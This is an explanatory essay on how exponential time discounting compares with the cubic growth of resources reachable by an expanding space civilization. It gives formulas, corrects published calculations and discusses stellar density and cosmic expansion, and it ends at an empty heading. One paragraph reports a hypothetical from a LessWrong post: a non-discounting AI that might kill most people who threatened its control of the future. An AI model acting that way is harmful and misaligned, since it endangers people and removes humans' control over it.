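# Whether exponential discounting outweighs the growth of reachable cosmic resources

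## Discounting, growth and the stakes of a cosmic future

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to compare policies whose costs and benefits fall in different years. The usual method, exponential discounting, reduces the weight by the same percentage for every year of delay. The effect is moderate over a decade or two, but enormous over the thousands or millions of years in which a civilization might spread to other stars. The energy and matter such a civilization could reach would also become enormous. For someone who discounts, the importance of that distant future depends on whether, and when, those resources grow faster than the weight given to them shrinks.

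### Exponential discounting

Let δ be the pure time discount rate, the yearly rate at which welfare itself counts for less merely because it comes later. A unit of welfare t years from now then has a weight of e^(−δt) today. This weight, called the discount factor, halves every (ln 2)/δ years.

| Discount rate δ | Half-life | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years | Weight after 1,000,000 years |
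|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 0.905 | 0.368 | 5 × 10^−435 |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.368 | 0.000045 | 1 × 10^−4343 |
| 5% | 14 years | 0.0067 | 2 × 10^−22 | 2 × 10^−21715 |

The present value of a future is the sum of its welfare, with the welfare at each moment multiplied by that moment's discount factor. If V(t) is the welfare produced per year at time t and δ is the annual discount rate, the present value is the integral of V(t)e^(−δt) from now onwards. If V is constant forever, this equals V/δ. For example, if one year of one person's life is worth one unit, a constant population of eight billion lasting forever is worth 800 billion units at a discount rate of 1 percent. This is the same total as counting the next hundred years without discounting and ignoring everything afterwards.

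Investors and governments more often use the consumption discount rate r, which applies to goods instead of welfare. It is usually higher because it also allows for later people being richer. Ethicists have long disputed whether anyone should discount welfare as such, but the calculation can use an assumed rate without settling that dispute.

### Why expansion through space falls behind

Discounting does not automatically favor the near future. If welfare grows exponentially at a yearly rate g, and g is larger than δ, each year counts for more than the one before it even after discounting. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Even a comparatively low pure discount rate of 1%*, makes this point against the idea that a 1 percent rate must concentrate value in the next hundred years. If population grows at more than 1 percent for a thousand years, the final century outweighs the first.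 (The comment goes further and puts most of the value in the final century, which would take growth of about 1.7 percent.)

The speed of light limits how long a civilization can sustain exponential growth by expanding into space. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, model a civilization that has used up the Sun's output and must draw on other stars. Its energy supply depends on the volume of the sphere it occupies. For that volume to grow at an annual rate g, the radius must grow at g/3, so the edge must move outwards at g/3 times the radius. This speed increases with the radius and reaches the speed of light when the radius is 3/g light-years. At 3 percent, roughly the recent growth rate of electricity demand, that radius is 100 light-years. At 15 percent, the rate that Nachtrieb and Smith think artificial intelligence could bring, it is 20 light-years.

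*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) traces the argument to McInnes (2002), who named the barrier the "light cage limit" and expected a civilization that hit it either to collapse or to limit its growth by common consent. But the geometry allows a civilization to keep expanding at a constant speed v. After t years it occupies a sphere of radius vt and volume (4/3)π(vt)³, so if stars are spread evenly, its resources grow as the cube of time. If it exhausted each region and moved on, it would have only the outer shell to live from, which grows as the square of time. Both rates are polynomial, so in the long run they are slower than any exponential growth.

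Any positive discount rate, however small, eventually outweighs cubic growth in resources. Each time the elapsed time doubles, its cube grows eightfold, but the discount factor is squared: a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.0001, and then 0.00000001. Each doubling therefore multiplies resources by the same amount while reducing the discount factor by a larger proportion than the last. A higher power of time would replace the eight with a larger fixed number, and a lower discount rate would slow the decline, but discounting would still prevail eventually. Tarsney relies on this result in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, which uses a model with cubic resource growth to test longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future mainly determine what we ought to do. His exponential comes from a hazard rate, the yearly probability of an event that wipes out whatever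 difference an action made, rather than from impatience, but the two are interchangeable in the formula.

At any constant positive discount rate, the discounted value of a quantity that grows as t³ eventually approaches zero, but this can take a long time. If each year's welfare grows as t³, it becomes a thousand times larger between year 100 and year 1,000. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the discount factor falls by a factor of only 2.5 over the same period, so the discounted value of a single year's welfare rises about 400-fold. At 1 percent, the discount factor falls 8,100-fold, and the discounted value drops to about an eighth of what it was.

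An early attempt to work out the dates went wrong at this point. In the LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future*, PhilGoetz (2011) imagined a civilization that starts at the center of a flat galaxy, expands at the speed of light and makes perfect use of every star on arrival. The number of stars it reaches grows at first as the square of time. PhilGoetz based the discount rate on investments that double every ten years, or about 6.9 percent a year, and reported that everything after the first ten years made up just 3.3 percent of all discounted value. But the integral of t²e^(−δt) at that rate is about 6,006 over all time and only about 200 over the first ten years, so 3.3 percent is the share of the first ten years, and nearly 97 percent of the value comes later.

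The post's broader conclusion does hold over longer periods. On the same assumptions, about 3 percent of the value arrives after the first century, and a fraction of about 2 × 10^−27 arrives after the first millennium. One commenter, gjm, complained that the result was obvious because a decaying exponential always overwhelms a modest polynomial. That is right about the limit, but it would not have revealed the error, which concerned how much value accumulates before the exponential dominates.

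### "Astronomical Waste" and its two remarks on discounting

The best-known argument that cosmic resources matter to present choices is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom argues that an advanced civilization could use starlight that now goes unused to support people living worthwhile lives, so every moment before colonization forfeits lives that might have existed. He estimates that each second of delay in colonizing the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, loses more than 10^13 potential lives if people remain biological, and about 10^29 if computers can run human minds.

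Bostrom concludes from this that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, should make reducing existential risk their overriding aim, rather than speeding up colonization. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A delay would prevent only some of the future lives that extinction would rule out. Galaxies last for billions of years, and human choices could plausibly shift the date of colonization by only years or decades, so the chance that it happens at all matters far more than its timing.

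Bostrom says the loss is enormous on any view, including utilitarianism, that adds up welfare across people and does not discount for time. He also says "some degree of time-discounting" would leave the conclusion intact, but he gives no rate or calculation.

A footnote adds that utilitarians commonly reject time-discounting, but may struggle to maintain this position if their actions could affect infinitely many people. Infinite totals are hard to compare. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, gives the example of two endless futures, one with one unit of welfare in every period and the other with two. Both add up to infinity, so an ordinary sum ranks them as equal even though the second is better in every period. Exponential discounting makes both totals finite, provided that welfare in any one period stays below some ceiling, and Ord names this as one of the standard motives for using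 it. He proposes a richer number system for comparing infinite totals without discounting. If a civilization's resources, and its welfare with them, grew forever as the cube of time, welfare would eventually exceed any ceiling. Its discounted total would still be finite at any constant positive discount rate, because exponential discounting outweighs cubic growth.

How much discounting "some degree" allows depends on which conclusion one has in mind. Both of Bostrom's remarks concern the size of the loss and come before the argument that safety outranks speed. That later argument depends on the billions of years that galaxies last, and a constant rate discounts the most distant years most heavily. Even the size of the loss cannot simply carry over. Tarsney estimates that an expanding civilization would remain within the supercluster for tens to hundreds of millions of years. At 0.1 percent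 a year, a single life ten million years from now has a weight of about 10^−4343. Multiplying that by 10^29, or by any other number in Bostrom's paper, makes no practical difference. A discounter's reason to care about colonization, if there is one, must therefore concern places much nearer than the far side of the supercluster.

More recent work has not filled the gap. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies a pure time discount rate of 3 percent to the question of when to launch AI far more capable than humans. But the paper counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves the impersonal question, which includes everyone who might ever live, for later. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, disputes Bostrom's claim that existential risk should take priority over everything else, because other actions could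 also improve the long-term future. The essay is addressed to altruists who are impartial about time, so it does not discuss a discount rate.

### Share and size

The share of all discounted value that lies in the far future is distinct from the size of the future's discounted value compared with what people have now. The far future here begins 1,000 years from now, the boundary that Tarsney uses. Its share can be negligible even if the discounted value of the future as a whole is very large.

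In an invented case, the population stays at eight billion for a hundred years, then jumps a millionfold and remains at that level forever. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the years after the first thousand hold about one part in 8,100 of the total value. That small share is still worth 36 trillion units, 45 times as much as a population of today's size continuing forever. The years between 100 and 1,000, which hold most of the total, are worth several hundred thousand times as much as that constant population.

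At a 5 percent discount rate, everything after the first thousand years, with its eight quadrillion people, is worth about sixteen minutes of one present person's life. But the centuries just after year 100 are still worth more than 6,000 times as much as today's population continuing forever. A discount rate can therefore make the far future negligible and still have little bearing on the second question.

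The difference matters most for an agent that acts on such sums. PhilGoetz noted that an AI that maximized discounted welfare might not expand beyond Earth, leaving life exposed to extinction, while one that did not discount might be willing to kill most of the people alive if they threatened its control of the future. The post treats discounting as protection against the second danger. It gives that protection only if the discounted stakes are small, and they could be large even if little value lies beyond the first thousand years.

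The simplest calculation of those stakes assumes that the frontier moves at constant speed through evenly spread stars, although real stars are clustered and space itself expands. It also assumes that value is proportional to resources, so that twice as many stars support twice as much welfare, and that each star yields its full value as soon as settlers arrive. Tarsney makes the last two assumptions while granting that new settlements might take time to become productive. Value could also grow faster than resources. PhilGoetz listed as a possible way out that knowledge might raise the value obtained from each star exponentially and without end, in which case the cubic limit on resources would no longer limit value.

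The last assumption is that the discount rate is constant and known. Someone unsure of the rate cannot just average the candidate rates, because the higher ones shrink distant value so quickly that the lower ones dominate the expected total. Ord describes this effect for an uncertain hazard rate, where the effective discount rate falls over time towards the lowest plausible rate. A calculation that uses one fixed rate from the middle of the range will therefore understate the value that an uncertain person should expect from the far future.

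## The discounted value of a frontier that expands at constant speed

If the discount rate δ is fixed and the density n of stars is the same everywhere, the present value of a civilization whose frontier expands at speed v has an exact and fairly short formula in terms of δ, v and n.

### The total

Measure time in years from the launch, distance in light-years, and speed as a fraction of the speed of light. With n stars in every cubic light-year, the civilization holds (4/3)πnv³t³ of them after t years. A convenient unit for adding up what it gets from them is the star-year, the use of one average star's output for one year. In year t the civilization collects as many star-years as it holds stars, and each one has a weight of e^(−δt) today. The present value is therefore the integral, from launch onwards, of

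(4/3)πnv³ × t³e^(−δt).

Only the second part needs any work. Integration by parts lowers the power of t by one and brings out a factor each time. The integral of t³e^(−δt) is 3/δ times the integral of t²e^(−δt), which is 2/δ times the integral of te^(−δt), which is 1/δ times the integral of e^(−δt), which is 1/δ. Multiplied together, these make 6/δ⁴, so

present value = (4/3)πnv³ × 6/δ⁴ = 8πnv³/δ⁴ star-years.

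Near the Sun, n is about 0.004, so at light speed the numerator is almost exactly 0.1 and the total is roughly 0.1/δ⁴. At a discount rate of 1 percent, that is 10 million star-years. The Sun alone, fully used forever, is worth 1/δ, or 100 star-years. A frontier moving at a tenth of light speed is worth a thousandth as much as one moving at light speed, which is still 10,000 star-years.

The total is most sensitive to the discount rate, which enters the formula as an inverse fourth power. Doubling the density of stars doubles the total and doubling the speed multiplies it by eight, but halving the discount rate multiplies it by sixteen. Assuming that ships reach nine-tenths of light speed rather than half raises the total by a factor of about six, while discounting at 1 percent rather than 2 raises it by a factor of sixteen.

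Tarsney's published results follow the same law, with a hazard rate in place of δ. He uses a much lower density, 0.000022 stars per cubic light-year, averaged over a sphere large enough to contain the whole Milky Way. He also assumes that the frontier moves at a tenth of light speed, that each star supports 300 million people, and that the action under study raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^−14. He measures the result in units of 10,000 years of healthy life, about what he thinks a million dollars would buy if spent on vitamin A supplements. At a hazard rate of one in 10,000 per year, the formula gives 5.5 billion star-years, which these assumptions convert into 3.32 units, the figure in his table. At one in 100,000, the table gives about 33,200 units, 10,000 times as many, as the fourth-power law predicts.

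Summing over separate periods instead of integrating makes little difference. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of preventing human extinction, includes a model in which humanity survives each century with probability 1 − r and the i-th century is worth i³ times the present one. The sum is (1 − r)(r² − 6r + 6)/r⁴, which is close to 6/r⁴ when r is small. The paper also shows that such values rise steeply as r falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 present centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and about 73,500 if it is 2 percent.

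Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, derives the same sum and proves that it is finite for any power of time. The proof compares each year's term with the one before. If value grows as the k-th power of time, the ratio is ((t+1)/t)^k × (1 − r). The first factor approaches one as t grows and the second stays below one, so the terms eventually shrink like those of a geometric series. The proof requires the risk r to stay above some positive level, and Muñoz Morán notes that it fails if the risk decays exponentially to zero.

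### Waiting for the launch

These totals are discounted to the launch date. If the launch is 100 years away, as in the reference case for the rest of these calculations, every total must be multiplied by e^(−100δ), which leaves 90 percent of the value at a discount rate of 0.1 percent, 37 percent at 1 percent and 0.7 percent at 5 percent. If the civilization captures the Sun's full output starting at the same date, the Sun's value shrinks by the same proportion, so the ratio of each total to the Sun's value does not change.

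Longer delays can greatly reduce the value of expansion. *High risk, low reward* warns that expansion would have to begin soon to add much to the value of preventing extinction. At 1 percent a year, launching 1,000 years from now reduces the 10 million star-years to about 460, which is still over four times the value of using all of the Sun's output from today. Delay makes very little difference at the rates that matter most in Tarsney's comparison. His action beats the vitamin supplements if the hazard rate is below about 0.0135 percent a year, and another 500 years of delay lowers this threshold only to 0.0133 percent.

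*High risk, low reward* gives two further reasons to doubt cubic growth. Demographers project a shrinking population, and even a spacefaring population would need an aggressive commitment to expansion to set out in every direction at once and keep going for many centuries. By the formula, a civilization that expanded in only a tenth of all directions would have roughly a tenth of the total value. Persistence matters less at ordinary discount rates. At 1 percent, a civilization that stopped expanding for good after 1,000 years and kept what it had would lose only about 0.3 percent of the value. The calculation would not apply if people never wanted the stars or had no use for them.

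### When the value arrives

A quantity that grows as t³ grows at a proportional rate of 3/t per year, which is 30 percent in year 10, 3 percent in year 100 and 0.3 percent in year 1,000. As long as 3/t is larger than the discount rate δ, each year is worth more than the last even after discounting. The discounted value per year therefore peaks at t = 3/δ, which is year 300 if δ is 1 percent. By then a frontier moving at light speed encloses about 450,000 stars.

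The average date, with each year weighted by its discounted value, is 4/δ. This is the integral of t⁴e^(−δt), which is 24/δ⁵, divided by the integral of t³e^(−δt), which is 6/δ⁴. Half of the discounted value arrives by about 3.7/δ. For a constant stream of value the average date is 1/δ, so cubic growth makes it four times as late. A faster frontier increases the value in every year by the same factor, so these dates do not depend on its speed.

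The same holds for the share that arrives after a given year T. Integrating from T instead of from zero, and dividing by the total, gives

share after T = e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = δT.

Speed and density multiply every year's value by the same factor, so they cancel. The table applies the formulas to three discount rates, with 0.004 stars per cubic light-year and time counted from the launch. The totals are in star-years.

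| Discount rate | Peak year | Average year | Total at light speed | Total at a tenth of light speed | The Sun alone | Fraction after year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,000 | 100 billion | 100 million | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 300 | 400 | 10 million | 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 60 | 80 | 16,000 | 16 | 20 | 4 × 10^−18 |

The share drops below 1 percent once x exceeds about 10. Tarsney's table shows the same threshold. At a hazard rate of one in 10,000, 99 percent of the value arrives within the first 100,451 years, or 10.05 divided by the rate. For a boundary at year 1,000, the share is under 1 percent at any discount rate above about 1 percent a year, and over half at any rate below about 0.37 percent. Most of the drop from nearly all of the value to almost none therefore happens within a tenfold increase in the discount rate.

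A launch 100 years from now changes these shares slightly, because the frontier then has only 900 years to grow before year 1,000. At a 1 percent discount rate, the share after year 1,000 rises from 1.0 to 2.1 percent.

### Stars that a civilization can use only once

So far we have assumed that each star produces forever. If the civilization instead exhausts each star on arrival and moves on, it uses up the 4πnv³t² stars its frontier reaches each year. The same integration then gives a present value of 8πnv³/δ³, multiplied by the number of star-years the civilization extracts from each star.

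Permanent possession of a star is worth 1/δ star-years on the day of arrival, or 100 at a discount rate of 1 percent. A civilization that got only one year's output from each star before the star became useless would have a hundredth of the earlier total, about 100,000 star-years instead of 10 million. If it could release a hundred years' output from each star at once, it would do as well as a civilization that kept its stars forever, and releasing more would be better.

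PhilGoetz thought this a better model than the one he used and expected it to make people worry "a lot less about the future," but its effect on timing is modest. The peak moves from 3/δ to 2/δ, and the average date from 4/δ to 3/δ. The share of value after T becomes e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), so at a 1 percent discount rate the share after year 1,000 falls from 1.0 to 0.28 percent.

### A small share of a large total

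With a 1 percent discount rate and expansion at light speed, about 1 percent of the total value arrives after year 1,000. That share is negligible compared with the value from earlier centuries, but it amounts to about 104,000 star-years, roughly a thousand times the 100 star-years that the Sun alone is worth if used forever. The value still to come doesn't fall to the Sun's level until about year 1,870. Even at a tenth of light speed, the value after year 1,000 is about 104 star-years, roughly the same as the Sun's.

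At a discount rate of 5 percent, by contrast, everything after year 1,000 is worth only 7 × 10^−14 star-years if the frontier expands at light speed. That is about two millionths of a second of one star's output. Even this could represent a large amount of life, depending on what a star can support. In the most crowded future that Tarsney considers, where computers around each star run the equivalent of 10^25 human lives, it would be worth about 700 billion years of life.

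Two rows of Tarsney's table show this without assuming any exotic technology. In both, the last 1 percent of the value arrives after about ten divided by the annual hazard rate, in years. At a hazard rate of one in 10,000 a year, that 1 percent is worth a thirtieth as much as the million dollars' worth of vitamin supplements he uses for comparison. At one in 100,000, it is worth more than 300 times as much as the supplements, even though it arrives more than a million years from now.

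Which sense matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between a project that produces benefits in 2300 and one that produces them in 4000 needs to know the share. If the question is whether space is worth a sacrifice at all, the amount matters, however small the share is.

### The calculation in "Rationalists don't care about the future"

PhilGoetz's derivation contains an error that is easy to repeat. He models the galaxy as a flat disk 100,000 light-years across with 100 billion stars. Their density falls linearly from about 38 stars per square light-year at the center to zero at the rim. A civilization that spreads from the center at light speed holds 120t² − 0.0016t³ stars after t years. He dropped the second term, which is negligible over the periods that matter and would lower the final total by less than a tenth of a percent.

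He took his discount rate of 6.9 percent (a = 0.1 × ln 2) from returns on investment. At that rate, the present value is the integral of 120t²e^(−at), which is 240/a³, or 720,667 star-years. Whether investment returns are relevant to the value of welfare is a separate question.

PhilGoetz's first draft mistakenly moved the discount rate out of the exponent and made it a constant multiplier, so the first decade's share of the value came out the same whatever the rate. A commenter, Dreaded_Anomaly, pointed this out and supplied the correct expression for the share. PhilGoetz replied "You are correct!" and rewrote the passage, crediting the commenter in the text, but maintained that the conclusion still held.

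The rewritten passage contains the second error, which gave the first decade the 97 percent of the value that belongs to the years after it. Apart from the factor of 120, the antiderivative is

−e^(−at)(t²/a + 2t/a² + 2/a³).

Without its minus sign, this expression gives the value still to come after year t. It equals 6,006 at t = 0 and 5,805 at t = 10, and PhilGoetz took 5,805 to be the value of the first decade.

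Dreaded_Anomaly found this too and, with the factor of 120 restored, gave a total of 720,667, of which 24,008 came from the first ten years. PhilGoetz replied that they must be evaluating different integrals. He argued that if the weight halves every ten years, about half the value should arrive in the first ten years, so 97 percent could not arrive later.

The check would work for a constant stream, but this civilization's holdings grow as the square of time. In year 10 it has 12,000 stars at a weight of one half, for a discounted value of 6,000. In year 20 it has 48,000 at one quarter, or 12,000. In year 30 it has 108,000 at one eighth, or 13,500, and the discounted value begins to fall after that. The check also counts against his own answer, because it gives the first decade half of the value and he had assigned it 97 percent.

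Dreaded_Anomaly replied that Matlab and Wolfram Alpha both gave 97 percent. PhilGoetz tried Wolfram Alpha and got the same figure. He accepted that either he or Wolfram Alpha must be wrong, but wrote "I think my math is probably right" and declined to spend more time on a post with so few votes. He conceded the first error but never the second, and the post still gives 3.3 percent as the share of the value that comes after year ten.

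The two did agree about a version in which minds run a hundred times faster and discount by their own sense of time. This acts like a hundredfold increase in the discount rate, so nearly all the discounted value falls in the first decade. Dreaded_Anomaly concluded more generally that for any future date, some positive discount rate is low enough that the years up to that date still matter. The share formula supports this, so a claim that discounters do not care about the future is incomplete without a rate.

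### Whether a discounter can ignore the stars

PhilGoetz drew the stronger conclusion from his calculation that "we need not even consider expansion beyond our planet." This does not follow even from his mistaken figure. If 97 percent of the value did arrive within ten years, it would come from spreading to 12,000 stars in that time, so a civilization that discounts the future would have a strong reason to start expanding immediately.

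In his own model, staying at one star forever is worth 1/a, or 14.4 star-years, at his discount rate. Expanding is worth 720,667 star-years, about 50,000 times as much. Over the first decade alone, expanding is worth 24,008 star-years and staying is worth 7.

Another commenter, CuSithBell, came close to this objection by asking whether an agent that expanded anyway would end up with more of what it wanted than an agent with the same values that didn't. PhilGoetz said no, because expanding means giving up something else. CuSithBell replied that this contradicted the post's assumption that utility is proportional to the number of stars. PhilGoetz's answer is reasonable in principle, but in this model an agent would have to give up 50,000 times the home star's entire discounted output just to cancel the gain from expanding.

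Part of that advantage comes from starting in the galaxy's crowded center. With the density of stars found near the Sun and a spherical frontier expanding at light speed, the present value at a 6.9 percent discount rate is 8π × 0.004/a⁴, or about 4,400 star-years, which is still about 300 times the 14 star-years from the Sun alone.

His claim is stronger if ships are slow. At a tenth of light speed, the 4,400 star-years become 4.4, and all the other stars together add less than a third of what the Sun provides. The smooth density is only a rough guide here, because half of the value in the formula arrives before the frontier encloses three stars. An agent with that discount rate and those ships might reasonably decide that the voyage was not worth its cost, but a gain of 30 percent is still large enough to include in the calculation.

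PhilGoetz also wrote that the eventual extinction of a civilization confined to one planet would scarcely matter. At his discount rate this is correct, since extinction a thousand years from now would remove less than one part in 10^30 of the value of using the Sun forever. But never leaving the planet would lose much more value, most of it within the first century.

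## How the supply of stars departs from cubic growth

At a discount rate of δ per year, a frontier moving at a fraction v of light speed has travelled 4v/δ light-years by the average date at which its discounted value accrues. At light speed, this distance is 40 light-years for a discount rate of 10 percent, 400 for 1 percent and 4,000 for 0.1 percent. It reaches millions of light-years only for rates near 0.0001 percent. At a tenth of light speed, every distance is ten times shorter. The density of stars around the Sun is fairly even over hundreds of light-years but varies enormously beyond that. A uniform sphere is therefore a good model at a discount rate of 1 percent but a bad one at 0.01 percent.

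For each boundary on the way out, the table gives the discount rate δ at which 4v/δ equals the boundary's distance. The star counts for the Milky Way and the Virgo Supercluster come from Tarsney. The last row is the limit that the expansion of space sets on any journey starting now, which Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

| Boundary | Distance (light-years) | Stars within it | Rate at light speed (% a year) | Rate at a tenth of light speed (% a year) |
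|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system | 4.3 | 3 | 93 | 9.3 |
| 10 parsecs | 32.6 | 371 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Top of the galaxy's disc | 1,000 | 17 million | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Far edge of the Milky Way | 130,000 | 2 × 10^11 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million | about 10^12 | 0.00016 | 0.000016 |
| Edge of the Virgo Supercluster | 55 million | 2 × 10^14 | 0.000007 | 0.0000007 |
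| Limit of cosmic expansion | 16.5 billion | 10^21 to 10^23 | 0.00000002 | out of reach |

### The nearest stars

The reference density of 0.004 stars per cubic light-year is probably too high. In *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era*, Reylé, Jardine and colleagues (2023) counted 371 stars within 10 parsecs of the Sun, while the reference density implies about 580. Their count gives 0.0026 stars per cubic light-year, or 0.0031 including the 85 brown dwarfs, which are too light to sustain ordinary hydrogen fusion. They expect future additions to be mainly planets, cool objects and close companions of known stars, so new discoveries are unlikely to make up the difference. At a density of 0.0026, the discounted total for a light-speed frontier at a 1 percent discount rate falls from 10 million star-years to about 6.4 million.

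Density also fixes the rate at which all the other stars together are worth as much as the Sun. In the smooth model they are worth 8πnv³/δ⁴ star-years and the Sun is worth 1/δ. Setting the two equal gives

δ = v(8πn)^(1/3),

which is about 46 percent a year at light speed and 4.6 percent at a tenth of it. The density from the census lowers these break-even rates to 40 and 4.0 percent.

But at a discount rate of 46 percent, the average radius is under nine light-years, which encloses only about ten stars. The smooth model counts fractions of a star from the moment of launch, whereas real ships would travel more than four light-years before reaching any stars, then reach three almost at once. Summing over individual stars avoids this problem. A star at distance d starts to yield after d/v years, so it is worth e^(−δd/v)/δ, and the other stars together outweigh the Sun when the sum of e^(−δd/v)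 over all of them is greater than one. With the measured distances of the nearest stars, this requires a discount rate below about 42 percent at light speed, or 4.2 percent at a tenth of light speed. At these thresholds, Alpha Centauri supplies nearly half of the sum.

The smooth formula is therefore only about a tenth too high at the break-even point, but the error grows at higher discount rates. At PhilGoetz's rate of 6.9 percent and a tenth of light speed, summing over real stars cuts the other stars' value from 31 percent of the Sun's to about 20 percent. Alpha Centauri provides three-quarters of that, so the case for interstellar travel at that rate and speed rests mostly on one star system.

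These figures count every star as equal to the Sun, although most nearby stars are dim red dwarfs. Counting starlight instead makes little difference, because Sirius, 8.6 light-years away, emits about 25 times as much light as the Sun and almost exactly makes up for the red dwarfs. The break-even rate at light speed is then about 43 percent. This match is a coincidence of the Sun's neighborhood and would not hold for a civilization that started somewhere else.

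### The disc and the gap

The Sun lies in the central plane of the Milky Way's disc, and the stars thin out roughly 1,000 light-years above and below that plane. Until the frontier reaches that distance, there are stars in every direction, and the number inside it grows as the cube of time. After that, new stars lie mainly along the plane, and the number grows roughly as the square of time.

A simple model shows how much this costs. Let the disc be a uniform slab that extends a distance H above and below the Sun. A sphere of radius R gains new stars over its whole surface, 4πR², while R is less than H. Beyond that it gains them only over the band of surface that still lies inside the slab, which has area 4πRH. Discounting both parts and dividing by the cubic total gives

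share of the cubic total that remains = 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x/2), where x = δH/v.

If H is 1,000 light-years and the frontier moves at light speed, the discounted total at a 1 percent discount rate is more than 99.9 percent of what it would be under cubic growth. That share falls to 94 percent at a rate of 0.4 percent, 45 percent at 0.1 percent and only 5 percent at 0.01 percent. With slower ships, the drop occurs at lower discount rates. At a tenth of light speed, the share is still nearly 100 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent and is 45 percent at 0.01 percent.

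The real disc has no sharp surface. If its density falls off exponentially from the plane, with the same number of stars per square light-year, the shortfall from cubic growth begins earlier. For expansion at light speed, the discounted total is then 87 percent of the cubic total at a 1 percent rate, and 38 percent, rather than the slab's 45 percent, at a 0.1 percent rate. The figure for a 0.01 percent rate is also rough because the frontier passes the crowded center of the galaxy, about 27,000 light-years away, which the slab model omits.

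Once growth is quadratic, present value is less sensitive to the expansion speed and the discount rate. It rises with the square of the speed instead of the cube, and halving the discount rate multiplies it by eight instead of sixteen.

Growth nearly stops once settlers reach the far edge of the galaxy. They hold about 200 billion stars by then, and only a few dwarf galaxies lie in the more than two million light-years between them and Andromeda. A constant holding of N stars is worth N/δ, as with the Sun alone, so halving the discount rate now only doubles the total. At a discount rate of one in 100,000 per year and expansion at light speed, the uniform-sphere model overestimates the total by a factor of at least 500. It predicts 10^19 star-years, but the whole Milky Way would be worth 2 × 10^16 even if settlers held it from the day of launch.

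The gap also appears in Tarsney's results, which use one density of stars for the galaxy and a much lower one for the supercluster. At every hazard rate from one in a million down to one in 100 million, discounted value peaks in year 1.3 million, when ships travelling at a tenth of light speed reach the edge of the galaxy. In a uniform universe, the peak would have moved from year 3 million to year 300 million as the hazard rate fell.

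Andromeda has roughly five times as many stars as the Milky Way, but reaching it takes about 2.5 million years at light speed. At that speed and a discount rate of one in a million per year, Andromeda adds about 40 percent to the value of the Milky Way. The two galaxies are worth the same at a rate of about 0.6 in a million, because the discount factor e^(−δ × 2,500,000) is then one-fifth. At a tenth of light speed, the rate that makes them equal is ten times lower.

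### Beyond the supercluster

Tarsney's count gives an average of 2.9 × 10^−10 stars per cubic light-year across the Virgo Supercluster. *A Map of the Universe* gives a conservative cosmic average of five billion stars per cubic megaparsec, or 1.4 × 10^−10 per cubic light-year. The supercluster is therefore only about twice as dense as the universe on average, while the reference density near the Sun is 28 million times that average. A formula that applied the density near the Sun at these distances would overstate the number of stars by a similar factor.

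According to Ord, cosmologists often treat matter as evenly spread on scales above about 300 million light-years. Cubic growth could then begin again, at the lower density, for discount rates below about 1.3 in 100 million if ships travel at light speed. But the expansion of space carries groups of galaxies away from each other, so a ship covers less and less of the distance between them as time passes. At a discount rate of four in a billion, the average date of the discounted value is a billion years away, and expansion has already removed about a tenth of the cubic total. At light speed, growth on the cosmic scale is therefore close to cubic only over a roughly threefold range of discount rates. Ships at a tenth of light speed have no such range, because expansion removes a tenth of the total before they have travelled far enough for the universe to look uniform.

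In the standard cosmological model, the expansion of the universe accelerates, and distances between groups of galaxies eventually double every 12 billion years. Light that leaves Earth now will never reach anything currently more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls the region within that limit the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. A civilization that could sustain a tenth of the speed of light would reach a tenth as far and have access to a thousandth of the matter.

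The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, a loss of about three galaxies. After about 150 billion years, even light could no longer leave the Local Group, the 55 gravitationally bound galaxies that include ours. Ord concludes that there is little reason to hurry, because a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by as little as one part in five billion. That conclusion depends on not discounting. Someone who discounts may well have a reason to hurry, because at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a year's delay loses one part in a hundred of the value. This is 50 million times the loss to cosmic expansion, so the improvement needed to justify the delay would be that much larger.

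Much of this would change if the standard model is wrong about dark energy, the unknown component that drives the acceleration. In one extreme Ord describes, dark energy grows stronger with time, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and time may end. In the other, the acceleration is absent or an artefact of measurement, and the number of reachable galaxies has no finite limit. Neither would affect a calculation that uses a 0.1 percent discount rate, which gives practically no weight to anything a million years away.

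Other civilizations might also cap the volume. The physicist S. Jay Olson has modelled civilizations that appear at random and expand at a fixed speed. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), he measures their spacing by the distance within which an observer should expect to see one. Assuming humanity arrived at the average time, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) puts this distance at 1 billion light-years if they expand at a tenth of light speed, 2.4 billion at a fifth, and 5 billion at three-tenths. At half of light speed, the expected number visible anywhere is 0.24.

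If such a neighbor were a billion light-years away, two frontiers expanding at a tenth of light speed would meet in roughly four billion years, which would matter only to someone whose discount rate is about one in a billion or less. The distance estimate is speculative because the frequency of civilizations is inferred by assuming that ours is typical in its timing. The true distance would have to be more than a million times smaller for rivals to affect a calculation that uses a 1 percent discount rate.

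### How fast the frontier could move

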